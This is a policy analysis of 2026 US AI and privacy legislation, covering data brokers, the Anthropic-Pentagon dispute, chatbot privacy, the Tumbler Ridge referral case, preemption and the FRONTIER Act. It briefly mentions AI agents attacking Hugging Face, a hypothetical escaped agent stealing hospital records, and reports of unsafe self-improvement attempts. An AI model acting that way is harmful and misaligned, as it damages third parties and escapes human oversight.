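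The bill would also displace nearly all state privacy laws, according to StateScoop's *SECURE Data Act*. Supporters say one standard would be easier for small businesses, and Guthrie told a June hearing that America is competing with China on innovation rather than with Europe on regulation. But the displaced laws would include some state wiretap statutes, according to National Law Review. Americans have used those statutes to sue companies whose website chatbots record visitors' conversations.

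The bill is unlikely to pass. Republicans wrote it without Democrats, the subcommittee split along party lines, and the bill expires in January, when Democrats take over both chambers. Even bipartisan bills failed in 2022 and 2024. Mondaq's *House GOP Unveils Landmark Comprehensive Privacy Draft Alongside GLBA Proposal* attributes the 2022 failure to disputes over state laws and the right to sue, both of which are still unresolved.

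### Data that government agencies buy

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of someone's location records from a phone company. An agency can often buy similar records from a data broker, which may have collected them through a weather app or a game. Government lawyers have argued that a purchase is not a search, because the broker sells willingly. Federal law limits what phone companies can voluntarily give the government, but those limits don't cover most brokers. In January 2024 the NSA confirmed that it bought some Americans' internet records without warrants.

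Amodei wants Congress to close this gap. The best-developed proposal is the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would stop agencies from buying data that they would otherwise need a court order to obtain. The House passed it 219 to 199 in April 2024, but the Senate never voted on it. Opponents correctly said that advertisers and foreign governments could still buy data that the FBI could not, but this is a better argument for restricting data brokers' sales to everyone than for letting the FBI buy.

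AI makes it harder to draft a ban on agencies buying personal data, because they can buy conclusions drawn from the data as well as the data itself. Suppose a contractor buys location data, runs a model over it and sells the police a list of people who probably attended a protest. The police learn what the location records reveal without buying them. A ban would need to cover anything a contractor derives from data that the agency couldn't buy itself.

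The SECURE Data Act would do little about this. It exempts government bodies, though it would make their data purchases somewhat easier to see. Biometric Update's *US lawmakers push national data privacy rules amid state preemption concerns* reports that data brokers would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission, and companies would have to disclose the kinds of data they share with the government. But a company counts as a broker only if it gets half of its revenue from data sales, so a weather app that got 40% of its revenue that way would probably not have to register.

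*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats and outside groups want the new Congress to examine federal agencies' use of AI surveillance tools. Hearings could reveal what agencies buy, but stopping the purchases would take a law signed by the president.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in early 2026 was partly about this gap. Anthropic had a defence contract worth up to $200 million, and its models ran on classified networks. The Pentagon wanted its AI suppliers to allow any lawful use of their models. Anthropic refused to drop two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons.

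The Pentagon said mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that it had no interest in conducting it. It also said a private supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military could carry out. Anthropic replied that the law had not caught up with AI. In a public statement in February, Amodei cited the government's lawful purchases of Americans' location and browsing records as an example. He said the exceptions had not affected a single mission, as far as Anthropic knew.

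The two accounts are closer than they sound, because both sides opposed illegal surveillance. The sides disagreed about surveillance that might be legal. If the Pentagon had no plans to analyse purchased data about Americans, it would have lost little by accepting the exception. But it has thousands of suppliers, and good reason not to negotiate a separate list of forbidden missions with each.

On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label associated with foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked these measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case. OpenAI had signed its own agreement with the Pentagon and, after public criticism,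 added wording that ruled out intentional surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data. The Pentagon therefore accepted at least part of what Anthropic had wanted, though the word "intentional" is open to interpretation.

Anthropic lost government business by refusing, but it also gained many new users. Its limits also have gaps. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* notes that Claude reaches government through partners such as Palantir, whose software US immigration officers use to find migrants. It also reports that Amodei rejects mass surveillance at home but accepts the same tools against autocratic adversaries. That position offers little protection to foreigners whose data an agency collects incidentally.

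A contract is a weak substitute for a law, because the customer can switch suppliers and the supplier can't easily check what happens on a classified network. Amodei himself wants new legislation or even a constitutional amendment. But a contract can take effect in weeks, while Congress has been debating data purchases for years.

### Who can read a conversation with a chatbot

People tell chatbots things they might otherwise tell a doctor or a lawyer, but the law gives these conversations much less protection. In May 2025 a federal court ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations it would normally have deleted, because *The New York Times* and other publishers wanted them as evidence in a copyright case. The order, which ended that September, covered most consumer accounts and included conversations that users had deleted themselves. The court later ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million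 conversations after removing identifying details. Removing those details may not hide who wrote the conversations, as the tests on anonymised interviews showed.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has argued that conversations with AI should be legally privileged, like those with a lawyer or therapist. Courts have not created such a privilege. In February 2026 Judge Jed Rakoff in New York ruled that prosecutors could use documents that a fraud defendant had prepared with Claude. He reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer and that the defendant could not expect confidentiality under Anthropic's privacy policy.

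A legal privilege for everything people type into a chatbot would go too far. Lawyers' privilege covers legal advice, but people also use chatbots to write invoices and plan holidays, and the privilege might hide evidence of ordinary fraud. It could also protect AI companies. The publishers suing OpenAI wanted users' conversations to find out whether ChatGPT had reproduced their articles, and OpenAI would have gained from keeping them secret. A more reasonable privilege would cover only requests for medical, psychological or legal help, belong to the user rather than the company, and have an exception for serious danger to others. It would still protect people only in court, and wouldn't stop the company from reading the conversations or a thief from stealing them.

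According to Crowell & Moring, Senator Warner's proposed AI AGENT Act would let verified AI agents use major online platforms if they act in the consumer's best interest and protect sensitive information. An agent that booked a medical appointment probably couldn't then pass the diagnosis to an advertiser. This duty of loyalty wouldn't stop a court from ordering the company providing the agent to produce its records. Privacy would also depend on who verified the agents, because a platform that did so might learn which user was using each one.

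### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated systems flagged a ChatGPT account whose owner had described scenes of gun violence over several days. Employees reviewed the conversations, and some wanted to tell the police. The company closed the account but did not refer the case to the police, because it saw no credible and imminent plan to cause serious physical harm, which was its threshold for referral at the time. On 10 February 2026 the 18-year-old owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a school, and then herself. OpenAI contacted the police after the attack. It later found that she had opened a second account.

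Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI and demanded changes. The company agreed to set up a direct contact with the Canadian police and to refer more cases, including some in which the user had not mentioned a target, a method and a time. It said it would have reported the account under the new rules.

It is unclear whether a report would have prevented the attack. The police already knew about the attacker's mental health problems and had once removed guns from her home, and one more warning might or might not have led them to act. Privacy law did not prevent the company from making a report, because Canadian and American law both let a company disclose personal information in an emergency that threatens someone's life. The company had to decide for itself how much danger justified disclosure.

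An invented example shows why that is difficult. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, of whom 100 are planning serious violence. Its software flags 90 of them, along with about 100,000 other people, or 0.1% of the remaining users. Employees then read the flagged conversations and decide whom to report.

| | Strict threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous users reported | 60 | 80 |
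| Harmless users reported | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Reports that concern a dangerous user | About 1 in 18 | About 1 in 64 |

The lower threshold catches 20 more dangerous people and reports 4,000 more harmless ones, or 200 harmless people for each dangerous one. Many people would accept 200 unnecessary police visits to stop a school shooting, but some of those visits would be to people in a mental health crisis or teenagers writing horror stories. Other people, including some who have nobody else to tell, might stop confiding in a chatbot that could call the police. Under either threshold, employees also read the private conversations of about 100,000 people who had done nothing wrong.

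The real figures could be much better or much worse than these. Companies should publish how many accounts they flag, read and report, and the police should tell the companies how the reports turned out, because nobody can set the threshold sensibly without that information.

### Deletion, summaries and outside review

Deleting conversations quickly limits what can leak. It would not have prevented a referral in the Canadian case, because OpenAI found the conversations while they were still recent. But the attack came about eight months later, and a simple 30-day limit would have left the police with no conversations from the first account to investigate. It would also make it harder to detect spies who spread an operation over many accounts and months.

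The obvious compromise is to delete ordinary conversations soon and keep flagged ones longer. Anthropic's 2025 consumer policy allowed it to keep flagged conversations for up to two years. This is sensible if the software flags few people by mistake. In the invented example, though, more than 99.9% of the long-term archive would concern harmless users, unless the company deleted each conversation once an employee had cleared it. A court can also override short retention by ordering a company to keep everything, as happened to OpenAI. Legislators could require courts to consider a small sample before ordering a company to preserve millions of people's conversations.

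Automated summaries let a company study misuse without employees reading users' conversations. Anthropic described such a system, called Clio, in December 2024. Claude summarises conversations, and the system groups similar ones and shows analysts only groups above a minimum size. Analysts can use it to discover that many accounts are producing the same kind of spam, but it deliberately hides small groups, so it is bad at finding one dangerous person.

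A company could instead have a model summarise each flagged conversation for the employee who reviews it. That would expose fewer private details, but a summary can easily obscure whether the user was describing a real plan or writing a short story. Someone should read the relevant passages of the original conversation before calling the police.

Outside review deals better with mistakes of judgement. A privacy regulator or a small panel could check a sample of the accounts a company reported and of those it decided not to report. When employees disagree, as they did at OpenAI, the company could ask the panel for a decision within a day. Outside review also means that more strangers read private conversations, so the sample should be small and the panel should record every file it opens.

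Requiring companies to search for dangerous users would be riskier than reviewing the searches they already do. American law requires online services to report child abuse images that they find, but not to look for them. One reason is that a company searching on the government's orders may count as a government agent. Its search would then need a warrant, and a court could throw out evidence found without one. The clearinghouse for those reports received more than 20 million in 2024, far more than the police could investigate. Software can recognise many child abuse images by matching them to earlier copies, whereas a threat of violence nearly always needs interpretation.

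Identity checks raise the same conflict before a person starts using the model. A developer that gives vetted security testers a stronger hacking model has to know who they are. In 2025 an attack on a contractor for the chat service Discord exposed images of about 70,000 users' identity documents, which Discord had collected largely to check ages. An outside checker could confirm that an applicant qualifies and then destroy the documents.

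That works for a few thousand testers, but it is harder to stop an attacker from opening a second account, because a company can reliably keep out someone it has banned only if it identifies every new customer. Keeping banned users out does not seem to justify ending anonymous use for everyone, particularly when a banned user can switch to a downloaded model.

### Frontier rules and general data law

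Very few of these proposals depend on how capable a model is.

| Proposal | What it would apply to | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the GDPR | Almost all personal data, with an article on any kind of AI | Council position agreed; Parliament still to decide |
| SECURE Data Act | Larger companies that hold consumer data | In a House committee; expires in January 2027 |
| Ban on buying data without a court order | Government agencies | Passed the House in 2024, but not the Senate |
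| Privilege for chatbot conversations | Any chatbot | An idea, with no agreed scope |
| AI AGENT Act | AI agents on major platforms | Part of Senator Warner's July 2026 framework |
| Re-identification tests before release | Frontier models | Possible under the EU code, but not explicitly required |
| Limits on safety monitoring | Mainly companies that run frontier models | Company policies |

The last of these is the privacy rule that most clearly belongs in a frontier safety law. Incident reporting depends on monitoring users, so the FRONTIER Act and similar laws push companies to do more of this monitoring without saying what they may do with the results. Anthropic would exempt the information in incident reports from public records laws, but this exemption would protect companies' secrets more than users' privacy.

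A short clause could fill the gap by forbidding developers to use safety logs for advertising or training, setting a date for deleting them, and having the independent evaluator check who has opened them. Someone working for the developer will still have to read some conversations, but the clause would at least let users know when and why.

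## One law or several

In June 2026 Representatives Obernolte and Trahan put frontier safety, cybersecurity and jobs into one draft bill. Seven weeks later they took out the frontier part and introduced it separately as the FRONTIER Act. Whether to combine these subjects depends partly on what can pass Congress. The choice also affects the states, because a federal law can override state laws on the subjects it covers.

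### The Great American AI Act

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) is a 269-page draft with four parts, on frontier safety, the workforce, cybersecurity, and research and international cooperation. It reuses text from several existing bipartisan bills, including one on CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Combining bills gives more members of Congress a reason to vote for the package, but also more groups a reason to oppose it.

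The parts were not equally strong. The frontier part put binding duties on large developers, much like those now in the FRONTIER Act, and backed them with daily penalties. The workforce part was mostly education and research, such as scholarships, questions about AI in federal surveys and forecasts for the occupations most sensitive to AI. It also had a section on what employers disclose when they announce mass layoffs. For people who had already lost their jobs, it proposed only a study of an adjustment assistance programme. The cybersecurity part would have renewed the 2015 information-sharing law, supported the maintainers of critical open-source software and ordered a report on the security of model weights and data centres.

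Privacy had no part of its own and was covered mainly through data leakage, one of the threats on which CAISI would have written voluntary guidelines.

The draft would also have stopped states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, though they could still have regulated how people use them. Roll Call reports that Trahan's office said the draft would displace a California law on training data and part of another on watermarks. Federal rules would have replaced the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and state attorneys general would have helped enforce the federal rules. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the federal transparency and auditing duties would also have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

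The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that groups representing industry, labour and civil society all opposed the draft. The preemption clause drew the strongest objections. Brad Carson, who runs the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called it a "generational mistake" that would leave states unable to respond to new harms. The Alliance for Secure AI liked the focus on catastrophic risk but thought the draft took away more protection than it offered. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a letter in which 203 lawmakers from 42 states warned that technology companies would use the clause to get state measures struck down in court.

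That fear was reasonable, because "development" has no clear boundary. If a state requires a company to test a hiring tool for bias before selling it, a lawyer could call this a rule about building the tool or about using it.

Unions could reasonably object to accepting limits on state law in return for a set of studies. Industry also had reasons to be dissatisfied, since the draft left state laws on the use of AI in place and offered only three years of relief from the rest. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) describes a split between Democrats who wanted a compromise with Republicans and those who wanted much broader regulation.

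### The separate FRONTIER Act

The sponsors introduced the frontier part days after it emerged that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and a sponsor, called the bill imperfect but said Congress needed one that could pass before the session ended, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. By mid-November the bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, Crowell & Moring reports.

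The sponsors also changed the frontier rules. They added cyber weapons to the list of dangers, narrowed the preemption clause, and moved oversight from CAISI to a new under secretary, who could write binding rules.

Splitting the proposals into separate bills makes it harder to pass those that Congress doesn't prioritize. Better employment statistics, for example, face little opposition, but hardly anyone in Congress treats them as urgent, so they are more likely to pass as part of a bill that party leaders want. However, one disputed clause can block a whole bill, as happened with the general privacy bill of 2022.

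The sponsors were probably right to separate the frontier part. The workforce part of the June draft contained too little to justify delaying binding safety rules, and it would have done little for displaced workers even if passed.

### How scope and preemption interact

Federal law overrides a state law that directly conflicts with it, whether or not Congress includes a preemption clause. Such a clause can also displace state laws that a company could obey alongside the federal one. Lawyers call this a ceiling. A floor sets a national minimum and lets states require more.

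| | With a ceiling | With a floor |
|---|---|---|
| Law limited to catastrophic risk | States lose frontier safety rules but keep rules on work and privacy | States can go further on every subject |
| Law that also covers work and privacy | States may lose their rules on all these subjects | States can go further, and people in states without rules gain some protection |

Under a ceiling, including a subject in a federal law can therefore leave it with weaker rules than omitting it would. Suppose Congress required developers to report once a year on how their models affect office work, and barred states from adding to any duty in the law. A state then couldn't demand quarterly figures for its own call centres. Anyone who wants frontier law to cover jobs or privacy should settle the preemption clause first.

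A badly worded clause can also displace state rules on subjects that the law itself doesn't address. For example, a state might require developers to train their models to refuse requests to identify anonymous authors. Because that rule concerns how a model is built, the June draft would probably have displaced it without putting any privacy protection in its place. The July text would probably leave it in force, because that clause covers only rules on catastrophic risk. California's existing training-data law raises the same problem, since among other things it requires developers to disclose whether their training data include personal information.

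The technology industry's case for a ceiling is that inconsistent rules are expensive. At a December debate described in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Matt Schruers, head of the trade group CCIA, gave the example that some laws require companies to check users' ages while others restrict collecting the information needed for the check. CCIA counted 1,134 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, of which 131 became law. But very few of those laws concerned frontier safety, so a ceiling limited to catastrophic risk would remove little of the inconsistency.

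CCIA also estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast points out that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue, which depends on CCIA's assumption that preemption would speed up AI adoption. The estimate is too speculative to rely on heavily.

At the same debate, Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, proposed that Congress match the strongest state protections and leave the courts to resolve direct conflicts. Such a federal floor would be complicated to apply, because the federal law may be stricter on some points and the state law on others. For example, a developer would have to report most incidents by the FRONTIER Act's deadline, but meet California's shorter deadline when lives are in imminent danger. This would be inconvenient but manageable for a company that can afford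 to train a frontier model.

### What each proposal would take from the states

The proposals have come to differ more over preemption than over what counts as a catastrophe.

| Proposal | State rules it would displace | What states would keep |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Rules specifically about developing AI models, for three years | Rules on the use of AI; a part in enforcing the federal rules |
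| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting | General laws; rules on use, on protecting minors and on the state's own purchases; a part in enforcement |
| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Rules on those subjects that protect people less than the federal ones | Stronger rules |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | Some rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting | Not reported in detail |

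The word "new" in the July clause could lead to a lawsuit. It might mean that states could keep the laws they already have, but the Office of Rep. Trahan describes the clause as aimed at existing laws in California, New York and Illinois. The July clause covers less than the June one, but it might last much longer because the office's summary gives no end date.

States would keep a limited role in enforcement. *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would let a state attorney general who opts in sue a very large developer for breaking the verification rules. If the US attorney general then sues over the same violations, the state's case must pause until the federal one ends. An administration that wanted to protect a developer could therefore delay a strong state case by bringing a weak federal one.

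The same text also displaces some state law through a provision outside the preemption clause. If a catastrophe followed an assessment, victims could sue the licensed verification organisation only for wilful misconduct, proved by clear and convincing evidence, and could no longer bring ordinary negligence claims under state law. This protection might persuade more evaluators to enter the market, but it would also weaken their reason to be careful.

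Anthropic's position has been fairly consistent. In June 2025 Amodei wrote in *The New York Times* that a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws was too blunt, but that a federal transparency standard could replace state ones. Anthropic's draft bill seems to follow that approach. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill would override some state laws on almost the same subjects as the FRONTIER Act's July clause. If this is accurate, Anthropic would let the states do less on frontier safety than Trahan now would. A single standard would save Anthropic money, but the company has offered binding federal duties in exchange, which the proposed 2025 ban did not include.

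Both bills would also limit other federal agencies. Anthropic's draft would let only the Commerce Department seek to halt a model, and the FRONTIER Act would make the Commerce Secretary's emergency order the only federal way to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophe. Either provision would be hard to reconcile with the shutdown powers that the AI Kill Switch Act would give Homeland Security, so Congress would have to choose between the two approaches.

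### Who would run each agenda

No federal department could run all of these policies, even if Congress put them in a single law.

| Agenda | Main agency | What it can do now | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier safety | Commerce, through CAISI | Test models when developers agree | General power to demand access, set safety rules or halt a model |
| Cyber defence | CISA | Give orders to civilian federal agencies; warn and advise everyone else | Power to make a private hospital or water company install a patch |
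| Jobs | Labor, with state agencies | Collect statistics; oversee unemployment insurance | Good data on AI use; power to enforce the layoff-notice law |
| Taxes and public funds | Treasury | Collect existing taxes | Power to create a levy or a wealth fund |
| Privacy | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Act against unfair or deceptive practices | A general privacy law; in most cases, power to fine a first violation |

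The FRONTIER Act would fill much of the gap at Commerce. The under secretary could order an extra assessment after a serious incident and overrule a developer that had blacked out too much of a published report. Large developers would pay fees to cover the cost of registration. But only the Justice Department or a state could take a company to court, so the under secretary could find a violation that neither of them pursued.

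Keeping CAISI separate from the regulator seems sensible. Most of the centre's duties in the June draft were to evaluate systems and write voluntary guidance, for which it would have received $300 million over three years. A company may be less willing to show its unreleased models to a testing centre that can also punish it.

The Labor Department has a more basic gap, because the layoff-notice law relies on workers, unions and local governments to sue employers that break it. Adding a question about AI to the notice would therefore not give the department power to check the answer. Information about AI is also split between departments, because the Census Bureau, which asks businesses whether they use AI, is part of Commerce. Requiring developers to report how customers use their models would be much more useful if the law also required Commerce to share the results with Labor.

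Agencies also need to share incident reports. If an escaped AI agent stole a hospital's patient records, Commerce would want to know how it escaped, CISA would need to warn other hospitals, and health privacy regulators would have to deal with the stolen records. A short clause requiring the office that receives the report to pass it on would do more good than merging the agencies.

### The European Union and South Korea

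The EU spreads these subjects over several laws. The AI Act covers the most capable models, the GDPR covers personal data, and the Cyber Resilience Act covers insecure products. Unemployment benefits and most taxes remain national. An EU fund helps retrain people after large layoffs. Since 2021 it has applied whatever the cause of the layoffs, including trade and automation.

The EU AI Act generally prevents member states from adding their own restrictions on the development and sale of AI systems, but it explicitly lets them give workers stronger protection when employers use AI. It also leaves the GDPR in force. An American law could similarly set a single standard for catastrophic risk and let states make their own rules on employment and privacy.

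The disadvantage is that the laws overlap, so a company that suffers one attack may have to report it to several authorities under different deadlines. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a single online entry point for many of these reports, which would reduce the paperwork without merging the laws.

South Korea went further towards a single law. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, covers support for the AI industry, labels on AI-generated content, "high-impact" uses such as hiring, and safety duties for models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. The science ministry leads on all of it. South Korea made the law this broad partly by keeping the duties light. The highest fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, which is trivial for a frontier developer, and the ministry planned not to impose fines for at least the first year. But personal data remain under a separate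 law with its own regulator.

### Congress after the November elections

Democrats will control both chambers from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats need at least four Republicans. To override a veto, they would need two-thirds of each chamber, which means 11 more senators and up to 31 more representatives if everyone votes. Taxes and spending can pass the Senate with a simple majority under special budget rules, but safety duties on developers generally can't. That difference is another reason to keep a transition fund for workers out of a frontier bill, though Trump could veto either.

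The most serious bipartisan attempt so far was narrow. In September the Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz negotiated with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, over a "duty of care" for AI developers. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that the proposal would have let the Commerce Secretary demand proof of reasonable precautions and send in government auditors. The senators also discussed letting the government ask a court to block unsafe models, and stopping states from enforcing their own laws on some of the same risks. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that the talks had stalled by 29 September. Trump had already suggested that existing law was enough.

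Two Democratic senators have broader plans. Mark Warner's framework, published in July, consists of separate bills, so members of Congress can support one without accepting the rest. The bills include the workers' transition fund and a SAFE AI Act, under which the standards agency NIST would lead the testing of models. Maria Cantwell's framework concentrates on developers and would require them to report, among other things, unsafe attempts by AI systems to improve themselves. She may have more influence over the result. The Rio Times' *US Democrats' Committee Chairs Take Shape* (2026) lists her as the expected chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, and a chair decides which bills the committee votes on.

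In the House, Trahan may go ahead with her revised FRONTIER Act without Obernolte, who had not accepted the changes by the end of November. The Democratic majority could pass it alone. But in the Senate, replacing the ceiling with a floor, which would let states pass stronger laws, could lose her the Republican votes she needs. Democratic leaders also face pressure against a ceiling. Bolden's *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies* reports that the groups have asked them to choose only committee chairs who reject federal limits on stronger state laws.

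Democrats also disagree about which committee should do the work. Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado wants a new select committee on AI to centralize the discussion. According to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*, Chris Van Hollen supported a joint committee, while Ron Wyden and Bernie Sanders, who expect to lead the committees on finance and on health and labour, did not commit. Cruz said that taking AI away from existing committees "makes no sense". Van Hollen then lost the 1 December party leadership vote to Chuck Schumer, who has not taken a position. In the House, some incoming chairs are lobbying against a select committee to protect their authority.

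Whether a select committee would help depends on its powers. Many earlier select committees could hold hearings but not send bills to the floor. A committee with those limits could examine how a cyberattack, a privacy breach and job losses are connected, then leave the drafting to the existing committees. Giving it power over legislation would speed up the process only if the current chairs gave up some of their own power, which they have little reason to do. The House can set the committee's powers in the rules it adopts in January.

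As of 4 December, senators had not agreed on a new committee, and Congress had not agreed on preemption, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told AP that Democrats might do well to align their proposals with the White House's March framework, which covers children, electricity prices, copyright, censorship and AI education. That could make a veto less likely, but it would add five subjects outside frontier safety to the bill.

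States are unlikely to wait for Congress. LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that California passed a law in September under which it will designate its own independent organisations to assess frontier models. Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November, and a Republican in Utah plans to reintroduce a frontier safety bill that the White House helped to defeat this year. Each new state law makes industry want a federal ceiling on state rules more, but it also adds to the protections Congress would have to remove to impose one.
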